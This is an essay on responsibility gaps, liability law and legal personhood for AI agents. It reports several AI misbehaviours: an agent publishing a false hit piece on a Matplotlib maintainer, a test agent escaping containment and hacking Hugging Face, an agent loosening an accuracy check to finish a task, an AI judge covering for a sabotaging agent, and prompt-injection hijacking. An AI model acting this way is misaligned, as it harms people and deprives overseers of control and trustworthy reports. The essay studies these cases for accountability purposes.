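Peter Königs argued in 2022 that we need not be too concerned about responsibility gaps even if they occur. Champagne disagrees in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), arguing that autonomous robots make decisions as human adults do but do not feel as they do, so the bad consequences of a robot's decision cannot hurt it. Champagne thinks most people would consider this combination worth avoiding.

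Königs is more convincing about some harms than others. A customer who loses a refund mainly wants the money back and the fault fixed. An insurance scheme can pay without anyone being blamed, and a company that has to fund the scheme has a reason to fix the fault. But Sparrow argues that relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to an account of who was responsible and what their reasons were, which compensation does not provide.

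Danaher has since argued that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where even the best option wrongs somebody. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that guilt.

The Truthdig article discusses the same burden, which medical ethicists call "moral residue", and reaches the opposite conclusion, that living with it after a hard choice is part of being moral. That seems too strict if it means a doctor must suffer for a choice nobody could have made better. But Danaher's argument covers only the choice between the patients. People still decide to hand such choices to a machine, and other people may have decided to buy only one ventilator. A hospital should not be able to avoid questions about either decision by saying that a machine chose the patient.

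*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest that the first involves a lack of knowledge and the second a lack of control. An incident in February 2026 involved both.

### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a library of code for drawing charts. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

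In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explains why he rejected the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent made false claims and tried to shame him into accepting the change. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

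The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down. The file also had rules against being an asshole and leaking private information, with everything else fair game.

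Nobody has been able to confirm this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. The agent was active for 59 hours without a long break, and it researched and wrote its posts faster than a person could have. This is evidence that software wrote the posts, but weaker evidence that no one asked for them.

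If the operator directed or approved the attack, there is no responsibility gap, because they used the agent to do what they wanted. The argument from Matthias and Sparrow applies only if the agent acted alone. In that case, the operator probably could not have predicted an attack on Shambaugh. But they had sent a combative agent to offer code to strangers, some of whom were bound to reject the code, and had let the agent publish whatever it wrote. The operator could have foreseen that the agent would eventually post something nasty about someone, and could have prevented this by reading posts that named people before they were published.

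The operator did not know when the line about not standing down entered the file, and the agent could edit the file. If the agent added the line, the operator did not choose that part of its personality, but did let the agent change its personality without checking the result. The operator would then be to blame for poor supervision rather than poor instructions.

The operator knew about the attack once people had complained, if not before. They told the agent to act more professionally and, according to Shambaugh, the agent said it had been advised to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers. But the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. The attack also stayed online after the agent had posted an apology. Someone who thinks the operator was blameless for the original post can still blame them for leaving it up.

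Each of Shambaugh's three explanations leaves a person to blame, so the incident was not a responsibility gap on any of them. It was a failure of accountability, because the operator explained only what they chose to and their anonymity protected them from any consequences. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator had rotated between several AI models. Shambaugh adds that the models came from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A named human-of-record would have helped only if the sites where the agent posted had refused to deal with agents that lacked one.

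The operator may not be the only person to blame. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) proposes tracing responsibility with a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something and chooses to act on it is responsible for that choice. A language model may suggest an attack, but the agent's software controls whether it is posted, and the owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

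This principle is useful because it stops an operator from blaming everything on the model, but applied strictly, it would be too lenient on suppliers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software with a standard personality file that agents are encouraged to rewrite. The models behind it produced an attack that Shambaugh says ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write through their own websites. Burgess accepts that negligence by a supplier or a user could change how blame is divided. Matthias has also come to emphasise suppliers, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

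### How much depended on each party?

When several people and systems contribute to a harm, it helps to know how much depended on each. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this using structural causal models. A party that was not a cause of the outcome scores 0. A party that was a cause scores

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

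Suppose an AI agent and two human reviewers all approve a fraudulent payment. If the payment needed all three approvals, any of them could have stopped it, so k is 0 and each scores 1. Suppose instead that three agents approve the payment and any one approval would have been enough. Two of them would have to refuse before the third's refusal made a difference, so k is 2 and each scores 1/3.

| Approvals needed, when all three parties approve | k | Score for each party |
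|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| One | 2 | 1/3 |

More generally, if n parties approve and the payment needs m approvals, each scores 1/(n − m + 1). The scores are not shares of a fixed total. In the first row they add up to 3 because three people or systems could each have prevented the loss.

Running redundant copies of an agent lowers each copy's responsibility score. If a company runs 100 copies, any one of which could have approved the payment, and all of them approved it, each scores 1/100 because 99 others did the same. The company's decision to switch the agents on still scores 1, however many copies it runs, because otherwise none of them would have approved anything. An investigator who looked only at the copies would miss the company's responsibility.

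The score also depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose two agents send the same payment order, and the bank carries out the one that arrives first and ignores the other as a duplicate. If the model includes only who sent an order, each agent scores 1/2. If logs show which order the bank carried out and the model includes that detail, the first agent can score 1 and the second 0.

Someone can score high without having done wrong. In a simple model of the Matplotlib incident, the agent scores 1 for the attack because it wrote the post, and the operator scores 1 because they ran the agent. Shambaugh probably scores 1 too, since the agent would have had nothing to complain about if he had accepted its code, but nobody would blame him as much as the operator. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

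Chockler and Halpern propose a separate measure, the degree of blame, that accounts for what a party knew. It is the average of the party's possible responsibility scores, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility score of 1 and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

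In the payment example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the request is fraudulent, and the payment cannot go out without her approval. Her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If a check she was supposed to make would have revealed the fraud, we can instead calculate blame from what she should have known, which raises it to 1. This is the formal version of the reply about negligence. The operator of MJ Rathbun may have thought an attack very unlikely, but this excuses them only if they considered the risk as carefully as they should have.

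Even this measure does not capture moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and what else a person could have done. A reviewer who knowingly approves a fraud because someone threatened her family has the same degree of blame as one who does it for a share of the money. Courts also have their own rules, and Chockler and Halpern note that American law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury.

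### How do people assign responsibility?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how ordinary people judge such cases. The first study had 50 participants from the UK and the US, and the other four had about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. They also rated how much each party was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the losses.

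The second study varied how much the AI decided. Participants read one of three versions, and their average ratings for causing the harm were:

| What the AI decided | AI | Human user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking accounts | 62 | 82 |
| The means: the user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The goal and the means: it sought power and chose hacking to get it | 78 | 48 |

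These participants judged the AI very differently when it had chosen to commit the crime as a means to its goal. When it had, their judgments did not differ significantly according to whether the AI or a person had chosen the goal. This bears on the dispute over whether AI agents are instruments because people set their goals.

The differences between versions are more informative than the average ratings themselves, which are not exact measures of responsibility. In the third version, the user had set neither the goal nor the means but still received an average of 48 out of 100. Some participants may have thought that anyone who uses a powerful AI system takes a risk. Others may just have been reluctant to give very low ratings.

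Blame followed the same pattern. When the user ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI chose it, average blame was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Many participants apparently blamed a machine, which most philosophers think is a mistake. But the rating of 74 may only mean that participants thought the AI was where things went wrong, as someone might blame a faulty brake for a crash. Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom it is fair to blame, and the user's rating of 50 doesn't show that blaming the user is fair, because a survey can show only whom people blame.

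In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. This allows a comparison of how people rated a human and an AI for playing the same part:

| Part played | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the order to hack accounts | 82 | 56 |
| Carried out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asked only for money to be made | 51 | 27 |
| Chose hacking and did it | 93 | 80 |

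The human received the higher rating in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. A person ordered to hack a bank can refuse, so complying suggests that they wanted the result, whereas an AI system may seem to have had no choice. If so, people may rate AI systems as more responsible once they get used to agents that refuse orders. The ratings come from separate groups recruited for different studies, and the group that read the swapped stories was about seven years older on average. Age alone probably does not explain gaps this large, but it would have been better to randomly assign participants to one set of stories or the other.

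The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not run the tests. The developer's average rating for causing the harm was 78 in the first version and about 82 in the second, while the AI's was 54 and 73. Adding the developer barely changed the AI's rating from the second study but lowered the user's, and the drop was significant where the AI had chosen the means.

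These results count against Timaite and Castelle's concern that describing software as an agent will let its maker escape blame. Participants saw the AI choose to commit a crime and still rated the developer at least as highly as a cause. But the developer had behaved badly in both versions. A version in which the developer had tested the system thoroughly would show whether people blame developers for being careless or simply for making the system. It would also be closer to the case Matthias had in mind, in which everyone had taken reasonable care.

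People may see a user as less of a cause of harm when the AI is described as several parts. In their fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, the user's average rating for causing the harm was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system, though the user gave the same instruction in both stories. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the user's score would stay at 1 if the AI were split into two parts that were both needed. A lawyer defending someone whose agent had caused harm might therefore help their client by describing every component of the software to the jury.

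## How does the law make someone answer for an AI agent?

The law holds a person or company responsible for what an AI agent does, not the agent itself. This works when the victim can find the responsible party and that party can afford to pay. It works less well when criminals have hijacked the agent, and it fails when nobody can trace the owner. Some researchers propose dealing with untraceable owners by giving certain agents a limited legal status. That would help little unless the agent had money a court could seize. Registration, insurance and stricter liability for companies would probably help more victims.

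Someone can be liable for a harm without being morally to blame for it. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and the law can likewise make someone pay for a harm that is nobody's fault.

### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Suppose a café owner tells her AI agent to reorder oat flour. She normally buys 12 kg a month, but the agent orders 1,200 kg, and the mill delivers it with a bill for £2,400. The owner refuses to pay because no one at the café agreed to buy that much.

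The most detailed international answer is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template for national legislation from the United Nations commission on trade law. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, though the UN General Assembly has asked all states to consider it. Under it, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. Unless the two sides agreed on another rule, an agent's order counts as the act of whoever used the agent for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, so the order for 1,200 kg of flour would count as the café's own.

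UNCITRAL's guide to the template describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" for what such systems produce, in case it suggested a will. The rule would work equally well without this instrument view of AI agents, because a café also has to answer for what its human buyer orders, even though the buyer has a will.

Even if the order is attributed to the café, the café may not have to pay for it. An optional article in the template would release the café if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the mill knew or should have known that the café did not expect it. A mill that has sold the café 12 kg a month for years should probably query an order a hundred times as large. If the agent had ordered 24 kg, the mill would have had no reason to question the order, and the café would have to pay. The article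 therefore gives each side a reason to catch the errors it is well placed to notice.

It is harder to apply if the mill also uses an agent, because perhaps no one there saw the order. During the drafting, some participants suggested inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it to work. UNCITRAL left this out, so judges will have to decide case by case. Businesses can avoid some of the uncertainty by agreeing on rules beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May.

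The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would treat a human buyer differently. If an assistant with authority to spend £50 had placed the order, the mill could generally hold the café to it only if the café had made the assistant look authorised. Otherwise the mill could sue the assistant for claiming an authority he did not have, whereas it could not sue an AI agent.

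Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article in which the Australian legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal one. Current AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, hold property or owe anyone a duty of loyalty. The lack of a duty of loyalty could matter more than the fact that the AI cannot be sued. A human buyer who took a secret commission from the mill would be breaking a duty to the café. If the company that supplies the café's AI agent takes the commission instead, the agent has broken no duty, and the café must show that the company owed it a duty.

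The café might also want to recover its money from the supplier. UNCITRAL's template leaves that claim to other law. The claim would depend largely on the terms of service, which the supplier wrote.

### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, such as carelessly giving someone false information. The best-known case involving AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline did not actually accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and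 got no refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

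To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that relying on the information was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

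Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a question. The ruling also depended on a finding that Air Canada had been careless. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so there was no evidence that it had taken care. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won despite the same error.

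### Can a company blame its AI?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out one version of Air Canada's argument. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents of the bill.

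The law bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it creates no new liability, so the victim still has to prove a case. The defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether someone else was partly at fault. Suppose the café's agent had bought almond flour, and a customer with a nut allergy fell ill. The café could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the flour by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the switch or that the mill had mislabelled the bag.

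The forbidden argument and the argument about foreseeability may differ little in practice, because both rest on much the same evidence about how the agent behaved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that AI systems can behave in ways their developers and users cannot foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The law does at least direct attention to what people did. A café that argues the switch was unforeseeable will have to explain what limits it had set and whether anyone checked the deliveries.

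### Defective products and hijacked agents

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier for victims. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

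The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in place and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that was not careless must still pay for harm from a defective product. According to Legal Theory Blog, the directive treats software and AI systems as products, and weak security as a potential defect. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court may presume that there was one.

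The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The customer with the nut allergy might therefore have a claim against the maker of the café's agent, but the café could not use the directive to recover the £2,400 it spent on flour, nor could a customer in Moffatt's position use it to recover a fare. The losses from agents that buy, sell and negotiate are likely to be mostly of this kind, which the directive does not cover even though it is the EU's main new liability law for software.

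Hijacking creates another gap. A fraudster might hide instructions on a website for AI agents to send money to a certain account. McCullagh finds that the developer or user of a hijacked system is ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, for instance through poor security. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, but usually only if the defendant had exclusive control, and a successful hijacking suggests that the defendant did not. McCullagh concludes that existing law leaves some victims without a remedy, which is a reason to consider strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) or compulsory insurance.

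This gap may narrow as hijackings become more familiar. Once similar attacks have made the news, a company can hardly call an attack unforeseeable, and leaving an agent exposed would look careless. But the victim would still have to find out how the attack happened, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### Agents with no owner to sue

All these rules depend on having a person or company to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They expect such cases to become common. There is little sign of self-supporting agents yet, but some agents already have owners who can't be identified. The operator of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer, for example, came forward only anonymously.

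Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that the law could treat such an agent as a person for limited purposes. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. They argue that personhood is a bundle of duties and rights that societies create to solve practical problems, and that the law can assign these separately. An agent might have to pay for the harm it causes without having a right to vote or to go on existing. On this view, nobody has to decide whether the agent is conscious or rational.

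Ships and New Zealand's Whanganui River are two precedents for giving an AI agent its own legal duties or protections. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and, if the owners do not appear, sell it to pay the victims. Courts adopted this practice because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind foreign companies. The Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, reflecting Māori law, which treats the river as an ancestor that the local people have a duty to look after. The law therefore gives the ship mostly duties and the river mostly protections.

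The obvious alternative is to require every agent to have a human or corporate owner. Leibo and colleagues think this would not be enough. Owners might avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did, and the requirement fails if the owner is dead or can't be found. California has already weakened the first objection. The second is more serious, although when an owner dies, property normally passes to the heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. But the heirs may not know that the imagined agent exists, which would leave nobody in a position to apply this rule.

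A ship is also a better thing to arrest than an agent, because it is valuable and can only be in one place. An agent's software may be free to download, and a copy could be running elsewhere by the time the court's order arrives. A court could more usefully seize the agent's money, which Leibo and colleagues include in their proposal. But courts can already seize money without treating the account that holds it as a person. Personhood would mainly give victims a defendant to name in their claim and establish that the money belongs to the agent, so they would not have to wait for an heir to come forward.

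### Would an agent with property behave better?

Leibo and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argued in 2024 that AI systems should have some private-law rights, such as the right to own property. The threat of a fine can deter people and companies because they have property to lose, and it can deter an AI system only if the system also owns property.

If an agent could gain $1,000 by breaking a contract and the courts would catch it one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $4,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. An agent with no money cannot pay any fine, but one with $10,000 can pay a fine that large, so it has a reason to keep the contract if it cares about keeping its money.

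DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that such threats work on AI agents as they do on people. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could make the program finish by loosening a check on the accuracy of the results. The agent may correctly predict that this will hide an error, and do it anyway if it is rewarded for finishing. A scientist who did the same would risk their career, but the agent's ability to predict consequences does not give it a future of its own to protect.

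When an AI agent does harm, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it rather than on the component that chose the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

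The asymmetry limits what liability can do. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent its agent's mistakes, but something still has to stop the agent when it is about to loosen the check. DeBardeleben proposes that whatever suggests an action should never be the only thing that approves and audits it. The second reviewer must also differ from the first. In one set of simulated cases at Anthropic, an AI judge did not report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because it shared the agent's objection to the run.

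Future agents might care about staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, and penalties could then influence them much as they influence people. DeBardeleben accepts this possibility but says most current systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. Giving them such preferences could also be dangerous, because an agent that feared losing its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

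The evidence on current agents is more mixed than DeBardeleben suggests. Zhang and Shang's simulated agents, for example, shared far more energy when running out of it would stop them permanently. This suggests that Salib and Goldstein's proposal could change what agents do, and that DeBardeleben's warning about evasion should be taken seriously. It does not show that a fine would make an agent honest.

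Bearing penalties is only one part of accountability. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) draw on research about human institutions to describe accountability as a process with three phases. Someone gives an account of what they did, others question it, and the questioners then judge it and may impose a sanction. Cranefield and Oren ask what software agents would need in order to give accounts and to demand them from other agents.

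AI agents are better suited to the first two phases than to the third. An agent can answer questions about an order at any hour and accept new instructions to avoid repeating a mistake. Its explanation may be false, so a log of its actions is safer evidence. In the Moffatt case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt received an account and a promise to do better, but still had to go to the tribunal to get the money.

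### One company or a hundred

Legal personhood for AI agents could make it easier for companies to escape responsibility. A firm could give each of its agents a separate legal identity and very little money, then tell victims to sue the agent.

A company with $1 million can pay a claim for $1 million. If its owner divides the business among 100 agent-companies with $10,000 each, and one of them causes the same harm, the victim gets only $10,000 because the other $990,000 belongs to companies that did nothing wrong.

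Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so requiring each one to hold some capital would not solve the problem. An owner could split the business into even a few entities, meet the requirement for each, and still protect most of the money.

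Pooling the money would help only if the agents failed separately. If the 100 companies each paid their $10,000 into a shared fund, it could cover one $1 million claim. But if they all used the same model, and a defect in it led each of them to cause $1 million of harm in the same week, the claims would total $100 million and the fund could pay only 1% of that. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentive matters most, because only the developer can fix the shared model. But under current rules, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

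Borrowing capital rules from insurance would not be enough either. One such rule requires a firm to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving, usually over one year. Suppose a shared defect has a 0.3% chance of causing $100 million of harm in any year. The average loss is $300,000 a year, but the firm may not have to hold capital against it, because 0.3% is below the 0.5% chance of failure that the rule allows. Paying to remove the defect would then not reduce the capital the firm must hold, so the rule would give it no incentive to do so. Zucca therefore proposes adding up the liability of all entities under common control, making developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold enough capital to pay for that harm.

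The law could make an AI agent a legal person without limiting its owner's liability. Victims could claim first against the agent's money and then against the owner for the rest, so the owner would gain nothing by splitting the business. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance for each agent, modelled on a Roman device that did limit liability. In ancient Rome, slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. If the digital version kept that limit, it would also have the problem of the hundred companies.

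Even a legal status reserved for ownerless agents could be abused. If victims can claim only the money in the agent's account, an owner who expects the agent to cause harm has an incentive to disappear. Removing that incentive would require a deposit about as large as the harm the agent might do, and few owners would pay that voluntarily.

### Laws that forbid AI personhood

Several American states have decided against personhood for AI. Idaho was first in 2022, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its code. The votes on the measure were 26–6 and 93–2, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

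Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it does not seem to have become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, and quoted a legislator who hoped to bring back versions of his own AI proposals. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would ban personhood for AI systems and also declare that they are not sentient.

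Some of these measures had little to do with AI. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, but also for land, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. Washington's bill, which uses the same list, came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. The bill's sponsor was responding to what he called an anti-development agenda.

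Other legislators did have accountability in mind. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Tammy Nichols, who supported Idaho's law, said it was meant to protect human rights and individual accountability, among other things. The sponsor in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting accidents "onto the AI".

A ban on AI personhood only partly ensures that someone answers for an agent. It prevents a company from claiming that its agent is the legal person at fault, but Air Canada lost that argument without any such ban. It does not prevent a company from dividing its business among many thinly funded subsidiaries, each with an agent in charge, because ordinary companies are also legal persons and are cheap to form. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) expressly leaves the status of existing corporations unchanged.

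The bans rule out most of what Leibo and colleagues propose. The definition of personhood that applies to Utah's ban includes the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals (Utah Legislature, 2024), so giving an AI agent a status like a corporation's would be illegal there. It is less clear whether a single duty, such as keeping a deposit, would count as personhood. Utah's courts could presumably still seize money from an agent's account, since that does not require the agent to be a person.

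The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for settling the matter while the science of consciousness is uncertain. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes instead a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or one that they must review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. The present bans are less final than the article implies, because legislatures can repeal them at any time, but legislators seldom revisit a law that nobody is complaining about. A review date would also be useful for accountability, because if ownerless agents became common, a state might want to give them duties whether or not they had feelings.

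### Registration, insurance and strict liability

A victim needs someone to claim against, a legal ground for the claim and a defendant who can pay, and no single measure provides all three.

| Measure | What it gives the victim | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Registering agents and giving them identifiers | Someone to claim against | The agent never registered |
| Compulsory insurance or a deposit | Money, up to a limit | One defect affects many agents at once |
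| Strict liability for whoever deploys the agent | A claim without proof of carelessness | The deployer has no money or has vanished |
| Liability of developers for defects | A defendant that can often pay | There was no defect, or no company stands behind the model |
| Limited personhood for the agent | A defendant when no owner turns up | The agent has nothing to seize |

Registration comes first because the other measures depend on it. An insurer can't charge more for an agent with a bad record if no one keeps the record, and a court can't add up the liability of entities under common control without knowing who controls them. But an agent that has lost its registration might copy itself and apply under a new name, just as one with a ruined reputation can generate new keys. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the "phoenix company", which a business sets up to escape its old debts.

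They describe two kinds of register. One registers each agent individually, recording who operates it and what code it runs, and may hold a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. The other registers an agent only as part of a network of supervisors and colleagues, who must monitor it and share the penalty if it does harm. The second design makes it harder to start again, because a new agent needs others to vouch for it. But it relies on agents to monitor one another honestly. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat once they had seen one pass a check, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

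Strict liability would change who pays for losses that no one's carelessness caused. American courts often judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A firm makes the same comparison when it decides whether to have people review its agent's actions. In the earlier example, where the agent erred 1% of the time, review cost $10 per action and prevented $8 of loss, so skipping it was not careless under this test. If the losses fell on customers who had to prove carelessness to be compensated, those customers would bear an average of $10 per action. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for those losses.

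Strict liability still would not make the firm review each action, but it would affect whether the firm used the agent at all. If the agent earned the firm $6 per action and cost customers $10, a firm liable only for carelessness would keep using it, while a firm that had to pay the $10 would stop or wait for a better agent. Under strict liability, customers also would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect.

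Holding deployers liable would be hard on small businesses. A café that uses someone else's agent can set a spending limit, but it can't retrain the model, and one serious claim could close it. Compulsory insurance would spread that cost, and the café could use the premium to gauge the agent's risk before signing up. But insurers would struggle with a defect that makes thousands of cafés' agents fail together. For that risk, it makes more sense to follow Zucca and put liability on the developer, which can test the model before anyone uses it.

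None of this reaches an agent whose operator never registers it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the companies that provide large language models could refuse to serve agents without valid credentials, since these companies are few and easy to find. That would cut unregistered agents off from the best models. But anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer has published its parameters, without a company approving each request. An unregistered agent on such a model would still need to rent servers and trade with other people, so a registration law would also have to bind the businesses that host such agents or accept payment from them.

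## Will people come to depend on AI agents?

Organisations will probably come to depend on AI agents, because going back gets harder once they have let staff go and their competitors have cut prices. Randomised experiments show that people who practise with an AI that gives them answers often do worse without it than people who never had it, though the experiments lasted from minutes to a school term. There is much less evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. Society could also become dependent in a way that leaves most people with little influence, but that forecast rests on an untested argument about why institutions serve people.

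### Use and dependence

Dependence is how much worse off people would be after losing an AI system than if they had never adopted it. Suppose an insurance team settles 100 claims a day before adopting agents and 300 with them, but after two years could settle only 40 without them. If it then lost the agents, its output would fall by 260 claims a day. Dependence accounts for 60 of those, the drop from 100 to 40 in what the team can settle unaided. The other 200 are the benefit of using agents, which the team would lose even if it had kept all its skills.

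The figure of 60 is correct only if the team would have stayed at 100 without agents. If two more years of practice would have brought it to 110, its dependence is 70. Measuring dependence therefore requires comparing the team with a similar team that never had agents, rather than only with its own past. There will be no such team once everyone has adopted agents.

Dependence can be worth accepting. Settling 200 extra claims a day for two years would make up for settling 60 too few a day for more than six years. This reasoning applies less well to work that can't wait. If a hospital can suddenly treat only 40 emergencies a day, having treated extra patients last year doesn't help it treat the patients it has now.

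### Skills that people never learn

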